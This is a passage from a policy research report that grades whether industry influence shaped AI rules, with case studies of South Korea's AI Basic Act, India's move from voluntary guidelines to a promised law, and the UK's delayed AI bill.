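Each grade applies to one clause and one forum or set of meetings, so clauses of the same law can have different grades.

Documented influence requires all of the following:

- dated records show that the message reached a minister or drafter before they settled the clause;
- the clause then moved the way the message asked, compared with an earlier version;
- a document from inside government, or an admission by someone who took part in the decision, gives the message as a reason;
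- the researcher has looked for traces of the rival explanations and reported them.

A clause is consistent with influence when:

- the order of events fits, and the decision-makers had a chance to hear the message;
- the clause moved the way the message asked;
- nothing from inside government links the two, or a rival explanation fits the record about as well.

A clause is better explained otherwise if any one of these holds:

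- officials settled it before the message could have reached them;
- it stayed where it was, or moved against the message;
- a rival explanation left direct evidence and the forum left none.

Most cases will probably get the middle grade, which means that the record isn't enough to settle the matter, though readers will be tempted to take it as a yes. Carpenter and Moss compare claims of capture with a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing bitterly with his son a few days earlier. The argument is a good reason for the police to talk to the son, but it isn't enough to convict him. It helps to note beside each middle grade which document would move it up or down. If nobody can date the decision or find an earlier version, the clause should get no grade.

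Even documented influence falls short of capture, which also requires harm to the public interest. Sometimes a company simply has the better argument.

### Rival explanations

Researchers should check six other explanations for any change in AI rules. More than one can be true at once, and industry influence can still have played a part, a point Collier credits to the political scientist Sherry Zaks in his addendum. For each explanation, researchers have to ask whether it accounts for the change instead of the forum or affected the rules through the forum.

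Competition between countries is the most common alternative explanation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI, and argues that the belief is wrong. If fear of falling behind drove a rule change, the finance or security ministry's papers should compare foreign rules and subsidies, and the change should follow another country's move. But companies also tell officials that their country is in a race, so the researcher needs to find out who first showed the ministry the comparison.

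Pressure from the US government would leave evidence such as trade texts, embassy letters or a public tariff threat. The weakened clauses would be those that American firms dislike, whether or not local firms object to them. An American company can also ask Washington to apply the pressure, and the evidence of that request will be in American records, not in the host country's meeting lists.

A change of government is easier to check as an explanation. When it is the cause, the new party's manifesto or first orders set out the position, and rules on other subjects loosen at about the same time. If only the AI rule loosened, the election explains less.

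A crowded parliamentary calendar delays bills without weakening them. If that is why a bill is late, bills that no industry opposes should be late too, and officials should still be drafting in the meantime. If the text is weaker when it finally appears, lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

Sincere doubt about the risks is the hardest explanation to separate from industry influence, because a minister persuaded by companies and one with independent doubts would say the same things in public. Dickinson argues, without appealing to companies' interests, that the general law on fraud, harm and contract already covers most of what AI does, and that early statutes fix answers before the questions have settled. A minister with sincere doubts should have recorded them before companies got involved, and should want to reduce them. A ministry that cites uncertainty but keeps duties to report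 tests and incidents is therefore acting consistently with sincere doubt, since the reports would help reduce it. If the ministry drops those duties too, industry influence looks more likely, though cost could be the reason.

New evidence of danger usually pushes towards stricter rules, so it matters most as an explanation where industry lost. Signs of its effect are a dated incident or test result, followed by a change that officials attribute to it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes a possible example from May 2026. Less than a year after renaming the US AI Safety Institute and disparaging safety standards, the administration turned to reviews of AI models. By then, the National Security Agency was using a new model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. New evidence can also hide industry influence, because a government may tighten a rule in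 response, but by less than it would have without lobbying.

### South Korea

South Korea is a useful test of the idea that hosting AI companies leads to light rules. In May 2024 it hosted the AI Seoul Summit with Britain, where companies signed voluntary safety commitments. Seven months later its parliament passed a binding law, the AI Basic Act. Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that the act took effect on 22 January 2026, making the country the second jurisdiction, after the EU, with a comprehensive AI regime.

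Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes three sets of duties:

- transparency for generative and high-impact AI, including labels on AI-made content;
- safety requirements for the most capable models;
- wider governance duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields.

According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), companies can be fined for refusing an inspection, breaking a corrective order, or failing to appoint a domestic representative where the law requires one. Parts of this are stricter than anything most countries have. On the six-component scale, the act as written would score 2 each for legal force, penalties and its enforcement body.

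Industry won most of its concessions in the enforcement decree, the secondary rules that fill in the law's details. The Ministry of Science and ICT suspended fines for at least a year and limited investigations during that time to exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports these measures and calls the result a de facto deferral of regulation.

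*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min's opinion piece about the September 2025 draft, lists other gains. Fines can't exceed 30 million won, a little over $20,000. The ministry declined to add anything to the law's list of high-risk uses. It set the threshold for the most capable models at 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European figure, so very few models will meet it. The government also renamed the "National AI Committee" the "National AI Strategy Committee". Min calls the outcome largely an empty shell and expects the country's data-protection law to do the real regulating.

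Companies also wanted relief from the duties themselves, and that verdict doesn't account for their failure to get it. The November draft kept those duties "in defiance of requests from the industry" (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea unveils draft AI decree*). In December the ministry rejected calls to suspend them and promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

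The grades differ between parts of the law. Industry's campaign against the duties had no visible effect, so something other than industry influence better explains why they survived. The suspension of fines is consistent with influence, but the formal comments can't have produced it, because it was already in the September draft and the comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December.

Earlier talks with companies might have influenced the November text. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* mentions extensive consultation with stakeholders beforehand. But South Korea had also elected a new president in June 2025, and the ministry favours a "minimum regulation" approach, according to the US International Trade Administration. Either could also explain the text. Minutes of the ministry's meetings with companies in the summer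 of 2025 would help decide between these explanations.

This report does not grade the Seoul summit's influence. The summit plainly didn't prevent a binding law, but it might have made the law milder. Testing that would mean comparing the bills before parliament in early 2024 with the text passed that December.

### The Korean law at the end of 2026

The suspension of fines is due to end in January 2027. Kim (2026) reported in *Employers' federation says AI Basic Act penalties should wait longer* that on 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation was asking the government to extend the suspension. The federation argued that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria remained unsettled. Small firms and startups also said they weren't ready.

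Companies asking for more delay have a point. Cho (2026) reports in *Gaps in interpretation across the AI Basic Act* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duties. The government is still rewriting its guidance on which systems count as high-impact. Seoul Shinmun's *No room to slow AI down* (2026) reported a target of January 2027, or mid-2027 at the latest. But the companies' best argument therefore comes from the ministry's own slowness.

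Like the grace period, the planned budget suggests that the government puts AI development ahead of safety. In 2027 it plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times the less than 30 billion won planned for AI safety and trust. *Safety budget lags as AI breaches continue* (Park, 2026) took these figures from ministry data obtained by a lawmaker of the ruling Democratic Party, who has less reason than an opposition lawmaker to make the government look bad.

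Parliament is considering both stricter and looser AI rules. Ahn (2026), in *From managing high-risk AI to relaxing labels*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. A third would drop the labelling duty for minor edits such as colour correction.

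Amazon Web Services has praised the first year of South Korea's AI Basic Act, with its emphasis on guidance over punishment, as a reference for other countries (Shim, 2026, *AWS calls Korea's AI Basic Act a reference case for global regulation*). This shows that Amazon likes the approach but not that it helped shape it, though the remark may well turn up in another government's briefing papers.

Like South Korea, Japan wants to promote its AI industry, but its 2025 AI Promotion Act is much softer and doesn't allow fines on private firms. While South Korea's fines are on hold, a company that breaks the rules faces similar consequences in either country.

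But the two laws have different defaults. Korean officials have to decide to keep the fines suspended, and researchers could date that decision and compare it with the federation's request. In Japan, fines would need a new statute, so a company that likes the present arrangement only needs lawmakers to do nothing, and inaction leaves far fewer documents than a decision does.

### Influence that makes rules stricter

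Companies sometimes gain from strict rules. Required testing that costs $2 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue from a company with $1 billion in annual sales, but 20% from one with $10 million. The larger company might accept the cost, or even lobby for the requirement, to drive out the smaller one. If so, a researcher who looks only for weakened rules will miss this kind of influence.

The argument is old, and the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the American limit on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms could equally have stopped because of inertia, the difficulty of changing any American rule, or public support. They also quote the economist Roger Noll's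 warning about such arguments. Every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

The theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" holds that companies that profit from a rule can have allies who support it on moral grounds. Baptists wanted Sunday bans on alcohol sales for religious reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because the bans were good for business. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. That may be right, but to apply the theory, one must also identify a bootlegger, a named company that asked for a particular strict clause and got it. The same three tests apply to that company as to one that wanted the clause removed.

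California's SB 1047 is some evidence against the theory that large firms want rules they can use against small ones. The 2024 bill would have imposed basic documentation and review duties on the largest AI companies, for a narrow class of advanced models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might". This fits the fear of absent or weak rules that Wei and colleagues heard from their experts. But the case isn't decisive, because the bill spared small firms and so gave large ones no advantage over them, and the theory doesn't predict that large firms would support such a rule. The Korean case is harder to reconcile with the theory. The employers' federation and the startups there both want the fines postponed, whereas large firms that hoped to use the law against small ones would want it enforced.

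Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues instead that a single agency with power over all advanced AI would be a chokepoint. AI companies could sway it, and so could professions threatened by AI, for instance by demanding that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with licensed work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts in the open. He proposes that government license private oversight bodies, which developers could choose to join in return for protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models.

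Ball concedes that regulating almost any technology carries these risks, so they count against badly designed agencies more than against having an agency at all. Carpenter and Moss add that a rule can still be worth having under weak capture. Private overseers that compete for developers' business have a reason to go easy on them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but its success depends on whether they would work. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), a modelling study of regulatory markets, finds that some incentives would fail to attract good private regulators and others would harm the market. It also treats such markets as a complement to government capacity, so a government would still need people who understand AI models.

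### Safety talk that makes rules lighter

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies also use safety work, such as model evaluations, to steer governments towards voluntary standards. In the loop they describe, companies present evaluations as rigorous enough for the public to rely on companies' promises to act if a model crosses some threshold. But they also present the science as too young for binding law. Governments then fund the science, which lends more authority to the voluntary promises.

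The paper quotes companies making the second half of the argument. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A company can therefore talk about danger throughout a speech and still be arguing for lighter rules. The coding sheet's separate column for the speaker's position on rules captures this, but a simple count of optimistic and worried statements wouldn't.

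One could reply that the science really was immature, and that a law built on unreliable tests could do harm. Yew and Judge don't deny this. They say the technologies may well protect people, and that their concern is what else the technologies do. An argument can also serve a company's interests without persuading anyone.

Their example of open-source software comes closer to that. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the draft AI Act. The final law moved towards that request by exempting open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the act's bans or transparency duties. This match can support at most the middle grade until somebody finds a drafting record that connects the two, or shows that officials would have written the exemption anyway.

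## India: from voluntary guidelines to a promised law

In November 2025 India's technology ministry, MeitY, published AI guidelines that relied on existing laws and voluntary measures, and in December the government told parliament that the country didn't need a general AI law. In October 2026 the minister in charge announced that it did need one. The government's position thus hardened after the New Delhi summit of February 2026, whereas it should have softened if companies' speeches there had weakened India's plans.

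That order of events doesn't rule out industry influence. Companies had earlier chances to shape the guidelines, and the government relaxed a binding rule on labels for AI-generated media six days before the summit opened.

### The draft of January 2025

India preferred a light approach before any of these events. In April 2023 MeitY told parliament that it wasn't considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. That November it set up a subcommittee to find gaps in existing law and recommend a framework, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group.

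The subcommittee's draft report came out on 6 January 2025. It proposed a permanent committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries, Storyboard18 reported, and the public had until 27 January to comment. The consultation eventually closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal.

The draft already contained much of what industry wanted. Creative First, a film-industry site, describes it as pairing regulation with industry-led self-regulation. In its comments that February, the Internet Governance Project (2025) noted that the draft had aligned its principles with those of Nasscom, the main trade association of India's technology industry, among others. Those ideas can't have come from the consultation. If they came from Nasscom, it contributed them earlier, and an obvious route was through Debjani Ghosh, a subcommittee member who was Nasscom's president until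 late 2024.

Critics of the industry also had access. Access Now (2025), an international digital-rights group, thanked the ministry for including it in an AI safety roundtable on 7 October 2024. The Internet Freedom Foundation also sent comments, and in its summary of them it called self-regulation and broad ethical principles "helpful starts but simply not enough" (IFF, 2025).

### The Guidelines of November 2025

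MeitY formed a second committee in July 2025 to review the comments and write the final text, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee had eleven members, none from a digital-rights group. Five were officials from MeitY, its IndiaAI programme or the telecoms department, and two, including Ghosh, held fellowships at the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog. The other four were Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who chaired it; a partner at the law firm Trilegal; a co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry; and the researcher Kalika Bali.

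The *Guidelines* list Bali as an adviser to IndiaAI. The official launch notice, the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), lists her as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. A researcher who counted industry members from the *Guidelines* alone would miss her, the only member whom either list places at a large AI company.

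The committee asked anyone who develops or deploys AI in India to:

- obey existing Indian law, and show compliance when a regulator asks;
- adopt voluntary principles, codes and standards;
- set up a way for people to report harm;
- publish reports on the risks their systems pose in India, or share sensitive ones with regulators in confidence;
- explore "techno-legal" tools, which build legal requirements into the software itself.

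Only the first item is compulsory, and it already was. The committee also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing unless necessary, which would rule out most clauses like the permission requirement that MeitY imposed and withdrew in March 2024.

Some of the recommendations are worded more firmly and call for the government to "mandate" complaint mechanisms and "impose" obligations on companies in proportion to the risk. But no rule accompanied the document, so neither measure is binding until a ministry or regulator acts.

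On the six-component scale, the *Guidelines* score 3 out of 12. They get 2 for coverage, because they address everyone who builds or deploys AI, and 1 for an enforcement body, because they propose an AI Governance Group and a role for the AI Safety Institute without giving either the power to punish. They score 0 on the other four components. Ignoring the committee's advice carries no penalty, although breaking the data-protection law still carries one.

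Even so, the committee left room for a law. It judged a separate AI law unnecessary "at this stage", given "the current assessment of risks". Its action plan put amendments to existing laws in the medium term and new laws in the long term. The committee expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured. It suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months, or between August and November 2026.

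### Nasscom claims the credit

Two days after the launch, Nasscom said the *Guidelines* put into operation the model that industry, "led by Nasscom, has consistently proposed". According to PTI (2025), an Indian news agency, it said its call for proportionate, evidence-based rules was reflected in the voluntary measures, liability graded by role and risk, and incident reporting without punishment. The Business Software Alliance, which represents large software companies, also welcomed the document (BSA, 2025).

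Nasscom's claim of credit is weak evidence of its influence, because a trade association would claim credit whether or not it had earned it. But the match is real, and the committee knew Nasscom's work. An annex to the *Guidelines* cites Nasscom's playbook for developers as an example of a voluntary framework.

The committee's reference list suggests a more direct source. It includes a 2025 paper by committee member Amlan Mohanty on making AI self-regulation work, and work on incident reporting by two other members, Ravindran and Avinash Agarwal. For techno-legal tools, it cites another member's blog and an iSPIRT explainer. The members had largely worked out these ideas before they met, so whoever chose them had a good idea of what they would recommend.

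The government also set their direction. Their terms of reference called for a framework that promotes innovation while mitigating risks, and for guidance that would help Indian firms compete. The principle critics dislike most, "Innovation over Restraint", is one of seven published in August 2025 by a committee that India's central bank had set up. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) reports that S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, described avoiding prescriptive regulation as the government's conscious choice.

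Industry influence on the subcommittee is not the best explanation for the decision to go without a separate law, since the ministry had taken that position in 2023, before the subcommittee existed. Private lobbying before 2023 could still have contributed to it. The voluntary measures, graded liability and penalty-free incident reporting are consistent with industry influence. Comparing Nasscom's early 2025 submission line by line with the January draft and the November text could change that assessment. If the draft already had these features, the consultation didn't produce them.

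On 19 December the junior technology minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of parliament that the *Guidelines* saw no need at this stage for a "horizontal" AI law, one covering every sector. According to the official text, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), the *Guidelines* also created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. The title overstates their effect. Because the *Guidelines* are voluntary, only the existing laws behind them can stop anyone from deploying a high-risk system, where those laws apply.

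Some critics cared more about detail than strictness. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research firm, told DW, the German broadcaster, that the *Guidelines* didn't explain how India would achieve its AI objectives. The same report quoted praise for the light-touch approach, on the grounds that it would help local businesses compete abroad.

### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026, more than three months after the *Guidelines* and two months after the statement to parliament, so the speeches there can't have produced either one.

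Two stories from the Indian news agency IANS wrongly date the *Guidelines* to 2026. The later one, *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), dates them to February, which would mean India published its light-touch policy in the month of the summit. That would make the critics' case look much stronger than it is.

The possibility that anticipation of the New Delhi summit softened the *Guidelines* is harder to dismiss. In February 2025, five months before MeitY formed the drafting committee, Prime Minister Narendra Modi offered at the Paris summit to host the next one, and the launch notice called the *Guidelines* a milestone "ahead of" the New Delhi event. A host expecting the heads of OpenAI and Google may prefer to have a friendly policy in place when they arrive. That effect would come from hosting the forum rather than from anything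 companies argued there. An internal note from the autumn of 2025 linking the text to the guest list would be good evidence for it.

The official message at the summit repeated the *Guidelines*. A background paper that the Press Information Bureau (2026) issued on 15 February said they put innovation over restraint, and described AI as a catalyst for growth. Company leaders' views varied more. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the world urgently needed some regulation or safeguards, as it had for other powerful technologies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued for "smart regulation" of real risks. Michael Kratsios, an American official, rejected rules most bluntly, ruling out global governance of AI altogether.

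The largest investment pledges came from Indian conglomerates. Reliance promised about $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035, mostly for data centres and the energy to run them. These firms would gain from an AI boom, but a duty to test advanced models would fall mainly on other companies. The pledges also came after the government had ruled out a general law, and they run for so many years that nobody can yet check whether the firms will keep them.

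The summit's outcomes were voluntary. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, companies promised to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and settings. Both could be useful to India, where a model that works well in English may fail in Odia. But neither promise deals with dangerous capabilities, the subject of the promises companies made at Seoul in 2024. More than 80 governments endorsed the closing declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign the one in Paris. The commitments score 0 for legal force, duties, deadlines, penalties and enforcement, and 1 for coverage. They get no grade because there is no earlier version to compare them with.

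The Internet Freedom Foundation's objection, that the event made it normal for companies to help set the rules, is partly about access. By Gupta's count, companies and trade associations organised about a third of the public events, but that doesn't show that any rule changed. The government responded to such criticism by repeating what it had told parliament, that existing laws and sector regulators already constrain risky uses. Industry responded that voluntary measures can adapt faster than statutes. Both responses have some merit, but both depend on regulators enforcing existing laws, and the *Guidelines* acknowledge constraints on regulatory capacity.

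Officials were discussing a law within ten weeks of the summit. This is evidence against the critics' theory that the summit would lock the government into light-touch regulation, since a minister would then have found it embarrassing to propose a law so soon.

### AI-generated media: a looser label, a shorter clock

While the *Guidelines* were in development, MeitY was also drafting binding rules on deepfakes as amendments to the existing rules for online platforms. The October 2025 draft required a visible label on AI-generated content. The label had to cover at least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of an audio clip. Large social media platforms would also have to ask users whether their uploads were AI-generated and check the answers.

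Industry bodies objected to the fixed label size during the comment period. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, whose members include Google and Meta, considered it too rigid and hard to implement. MeitY issued the final rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force on 20 February. They replace the 10% requirement with a requirement for a "prominent" label, and exempt routine editing.

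The same text cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. For complaints about intimate images shared without consent, it cut the time from 24 hours to two. The October draft had proposed neither change, so companies couldn't comment on them in the consultation. These deadlines apply to unlawful content whether or not AI made it.

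So one clause loosened after industry comments while others tightened without any. The scale registers neither change.

| Component | Draft, October 2025 | Final, February 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | 2 | 2 | Binding rules under the Information Technology Act |
| Coverage | 2 | 2 | The same kinds of platform, though the final text exempts some content |
| Duties before release | 1 | 1 | A label, whatever its size |
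| Deadlines | 1 | 1 | A date to comply, with no date to prove it |
| Penalties | 1 | 1 | Platforms can lose their legal immunity for users' posts |
| Enforcement body | 1 | 1 | Officials can order removals, but nobody has the job of checking labels |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** | |

A total of 8 both times could make it seem that nothing changed, because the scale counts only whether a duty exists, not how demanding it is. Writing the quantity beside the score (10% to "prominent", 36 hours to three hours) fixes this, as with postponed compliance dates.

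The change to the label is consistent with industry influence, since the ministry received industry's objection and then changed the text as requested. But 10% of a phone screen is a large area, and an official could reasonably have dropped the figure without any lobbying. A MeitY note on the comments it received would show whether lobbying was the reason. The shorter deadlines probably have another explanation, because they added to the platforms' burden. The ministry may have relaxed the label requirement in return for faster removals, but no record of such a bargain has surfaced.

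The deadlines also show why strictness and safety should be judged separately. The Internet Freedom Foundation warned that three hours leaves no time for a person to review an order, so platforms will remove lawful posts to protect themselves. The rule is strict on companies, but it also gives officials more control over what people can read. Digital-rights groups raised the same worry about the permission clause in 2024.

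### From April to October 2026

The *Guidelines* had proposed an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, which the government created in 2026 as the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported on 29 April that senior officials expected the group to push for a unified legal framework covering every company offering AI in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. One official said that rules existed for internet companies, but that AI posed different challenges and its developers had to be accountable under Indian law.

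The story relies on unnamed officials describing what a new body was likely to do, so it is weaker evidence than a published work programme. The group also had other jobs, such as steering funds to a few uses of AI in health care, farming and education, and its technical advisers were to include industry representatives. Still, the story dates the move towards a law to April at the latest, six months before the minister announced it.

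On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, promised a consultation paper within a month. Speaking at the launch of a World Bank report, he put safety first and called deepfakes a nuisance that could cause huge problems, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). But he argued that a law alone can't regulate AI and that industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026).

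He went further fifteen days later, on 23 October, at a conference run by the broadcaster NDTV. He argued that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that now called for a law, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI quickly, but set out no duties for them. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), he gave no publication date for the consultation paper and no reason for the change.

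The two speeches are compatible. A law could set a few duties and leave the technical detail to companies, which might satisfy a minister who wanted industry to do most of the work. Such a law could also be quite light. Every component of the promised law's strictness score stays blank until the government publishes a text.

Something other than industry optimism at national forums better explains India's move from voluntary guidelines to a promised law. The move came after the country's biggest AI forum and went against the message that governments should keep rules light. The two October events were not government-industry forums, because the Indian government did not host them.

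### The telecom regulator's draft

The first detailed duties came from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). On 30 October it published draft guidelines on telecom operators' use of AI, with comments due by 27 November. Baburajan (2026), in *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*, lists the main ones:

- a policy on AI that the company's board has approved;
- a classification of AI systems by risk;
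- human oversight;
- reports of serious incidents;
- responsibility for the results of AI systems, including those bought from outside vendors.

The last of these matters most for operators such as Jio and Airtel, which buy equipment and software from many suppliers. An operator couldn't blame a vendor's model for cutting off customers.

The draft would also require approval before an operator uses a system, according to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). This is in tension with the national *Guidelines*, which advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals, although approval within a company is much easier to obtain than a government permit. Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* reports that TRAI hadn't yet set time limits for reporting incidents.

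These accounts support provisional scores. Legal force gets 1 because these are guidelines for firms that TRAI already regulates, and it would rise to 2 if the final text binds them. Coverage gets 1 because the draft applies to one sector, and duties before release get 1 if the operator approves its own systems. Deadlines get 0 until TRAI sets them. The enforcement body gets 1 because there is a named regulator, but its powers under the draft are unclear. Penalties stay blank because the reports mention none. Operators had no comparable set of AI duties before the draft, so it is a tightening despite its low scores.

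On 14 September TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, told an event run by the mobile operators' association that companies should assess risks, log AI decisions and test models before deployment, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). The regulator used an industry platform to prepare companies for duties it proposed six weeks later, whereas most research on forums focuses on messages from companies to officials.

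The national *Guidelines* explain TRAI's draft better than industry optimism does. They told sector regulators to take the lead, and TRAI's stated aim was to apply them to telecoms. The central bank's committee had already recommended similar measures for finance in 2025, including board-approved policies, vendor oversight and incident reports. Indian regulators seem to be copying one another, which would produce binding duties sector by sector even if parliament never passed a general law.

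### Why the government changed its mind

Security is the best-supported explanation. In May 2026 CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, issued a blueprint on attackers' use of AI to exploit software weaknesses, and the central bank urged financial firms to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks, according to a later post by BSA. On 23 October Vaishnaw gave risk as the reason. In November the government was considering whether to ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Concern about foreign models in the defence industry would give the government a reason to legislate that has little to do with the deepfakes Vaishnaw stressed on 8 October.

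Officials were already describing a legal framework in April, before CERT-In's blueprint, and they gave accountability as the reason. New evidence of danger can't have started the plan unless it arrived earlier than the public record shows, but it may well have led to the plan's announcement.

The committee's own timetable may explain the promised law. The committee had treated voluntary compliance as a first step and suggested a compliance schedule for August to November 2026, the period in which the minister spoke. On that reading, the promise was less a reversal of policy than an early move to the next stage, since the committee had placed new laws in the long term. Industrial policy could also have played a part, because a law that imposed security conditions on foreign models would help Indian developers. If so, the preferences of domestic companies would matter most, and Nasscom, which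 has both Indian and foreign members, would be a poor guide to them.

Security concerns probably explain why the announcement came in October, and the earlier plan probably explains why a law was ready to announce. The AIGEG's minutes from April to October could be used to test this explanation. If cyberattacks come up in them only from the summer onwards, that would support it. If complaints from Indian AI firms come up in the spring, industry would have helped make the rules stricter.

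The consultation paper was still unpublished on 6 December, about a month after Vaishnaw's deadline. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which linked it to worldwide concerns about AI and encryption. The explanation is plausible, since AI systems were quickly finding new results in cryptography that autumn, but it is also convenient for a ministry that has missed a deadline.

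For now, there are better explanations than company influence for the delay to MeitY's AI law paper, although the delay suits companies that don't want a law. Nothing on record shows a company asking for the paper to be delayed, and the ministry has given its own reason. MeitY's AI papers also aren't the only late ones. The government's committee on AI and copyright had promised a second paper by February 2026 but still hadn't prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

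That grade could change when the paper appears. The public has no earlier draft to compare it with, so a researcher should ask MeitY now, under the Right to Information Act, for the versions that existed in early November. Even a refusal that cites cabinet papers would show how far the proposal had got. The researcher should look for the clause on who checks the companies. On 8 October Vaishnaw wanted industry to do most of the regulating, and a law could give that arrangement a legal basis without adding an outside test.

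## The United Kingdom: a promised bill that did not arrive

The Labour Party won Britain's general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill, and the business secretary was arguing against one. India's policy became stricter after its summit, but the British government dropped first the planned date for its bill and then the planned scope. A delay is harder to trace than a deleted clause because there are no published drafts to compare.

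### Voluntary testing at Bletchley

Britain already had a voluntary version of what Labour promised. The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 was mostly about the dangers of AI. Its first roundtable covered the misuse of advanced AI, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). On the second day, governments and companies discussed testing.

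Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* reported that companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had agreed to let the British government test their latest models, in a deal that was not legally binding. The official text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognise the importance of working together on tests, and agree that new models should be assessed before and after release. No company promises to hand over a model, and the text sets no date. Governments also describe their role mainly as covering models developed in their own countries, which for Britain would exclude most of the leading ones.

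Britain used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which would do the testing. The arrangement scores 2 out of 12 on the six-component scale: 1 for coverage and 1 for naming a body that can check models but cannot require developers to provide them.

The theme of the Bletchley summit was risk, and a week earlier Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Optimistic speeches at the summit therefore don't explain why the tests were voluntary. If companies shaped that choice, they did so before the summit.

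### The first missed dates

Labour's manifesto promised in one sentence to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Computing's opinion column *IT Essentials* quotes the sentence in full.

The first promise weakened within weeks. Ministers write the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament and sets out the laws they plan. In the July 2024 speech, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls this wording more tentative than the manifesto's. The accompanying list of bills did not include an AI bill.

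Monica Horten, an independent policy analyst, looked for an explanation at the time. Horten (2024), in *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?*, thought the bill might simply be complex and need time, but also pointed to a Financial Times report of a meeting about the prospective bill. Kyle, the technology secretary, and Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, had discussed it with Google, Microsoft and Apple at the end of July. That was after the King's Speech, so the meeting can't explain the omission. (Horten's post carries the date 24 July, so either she updated it later or the date of the meeting is wrong.)

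The Financial Times also reported that ministers meant to have a bill ready by the end of 2024. Later press accounts describe a short bill that would have required developers to give their models to the institute for testing. In November 2024 Kyle promised the law within the next year (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp*), already a looser deadline than the end of 2024.

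### Courting investment

While officials worked on the bill, ministers were seeking investment from AI companies. The government hosted an investment summit in October 2024, and in December Kyle told MPs that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion pledged there was directly AI-related. In the same answer, he credited much of the investment to regulatory reforms "being called for by industry" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024).

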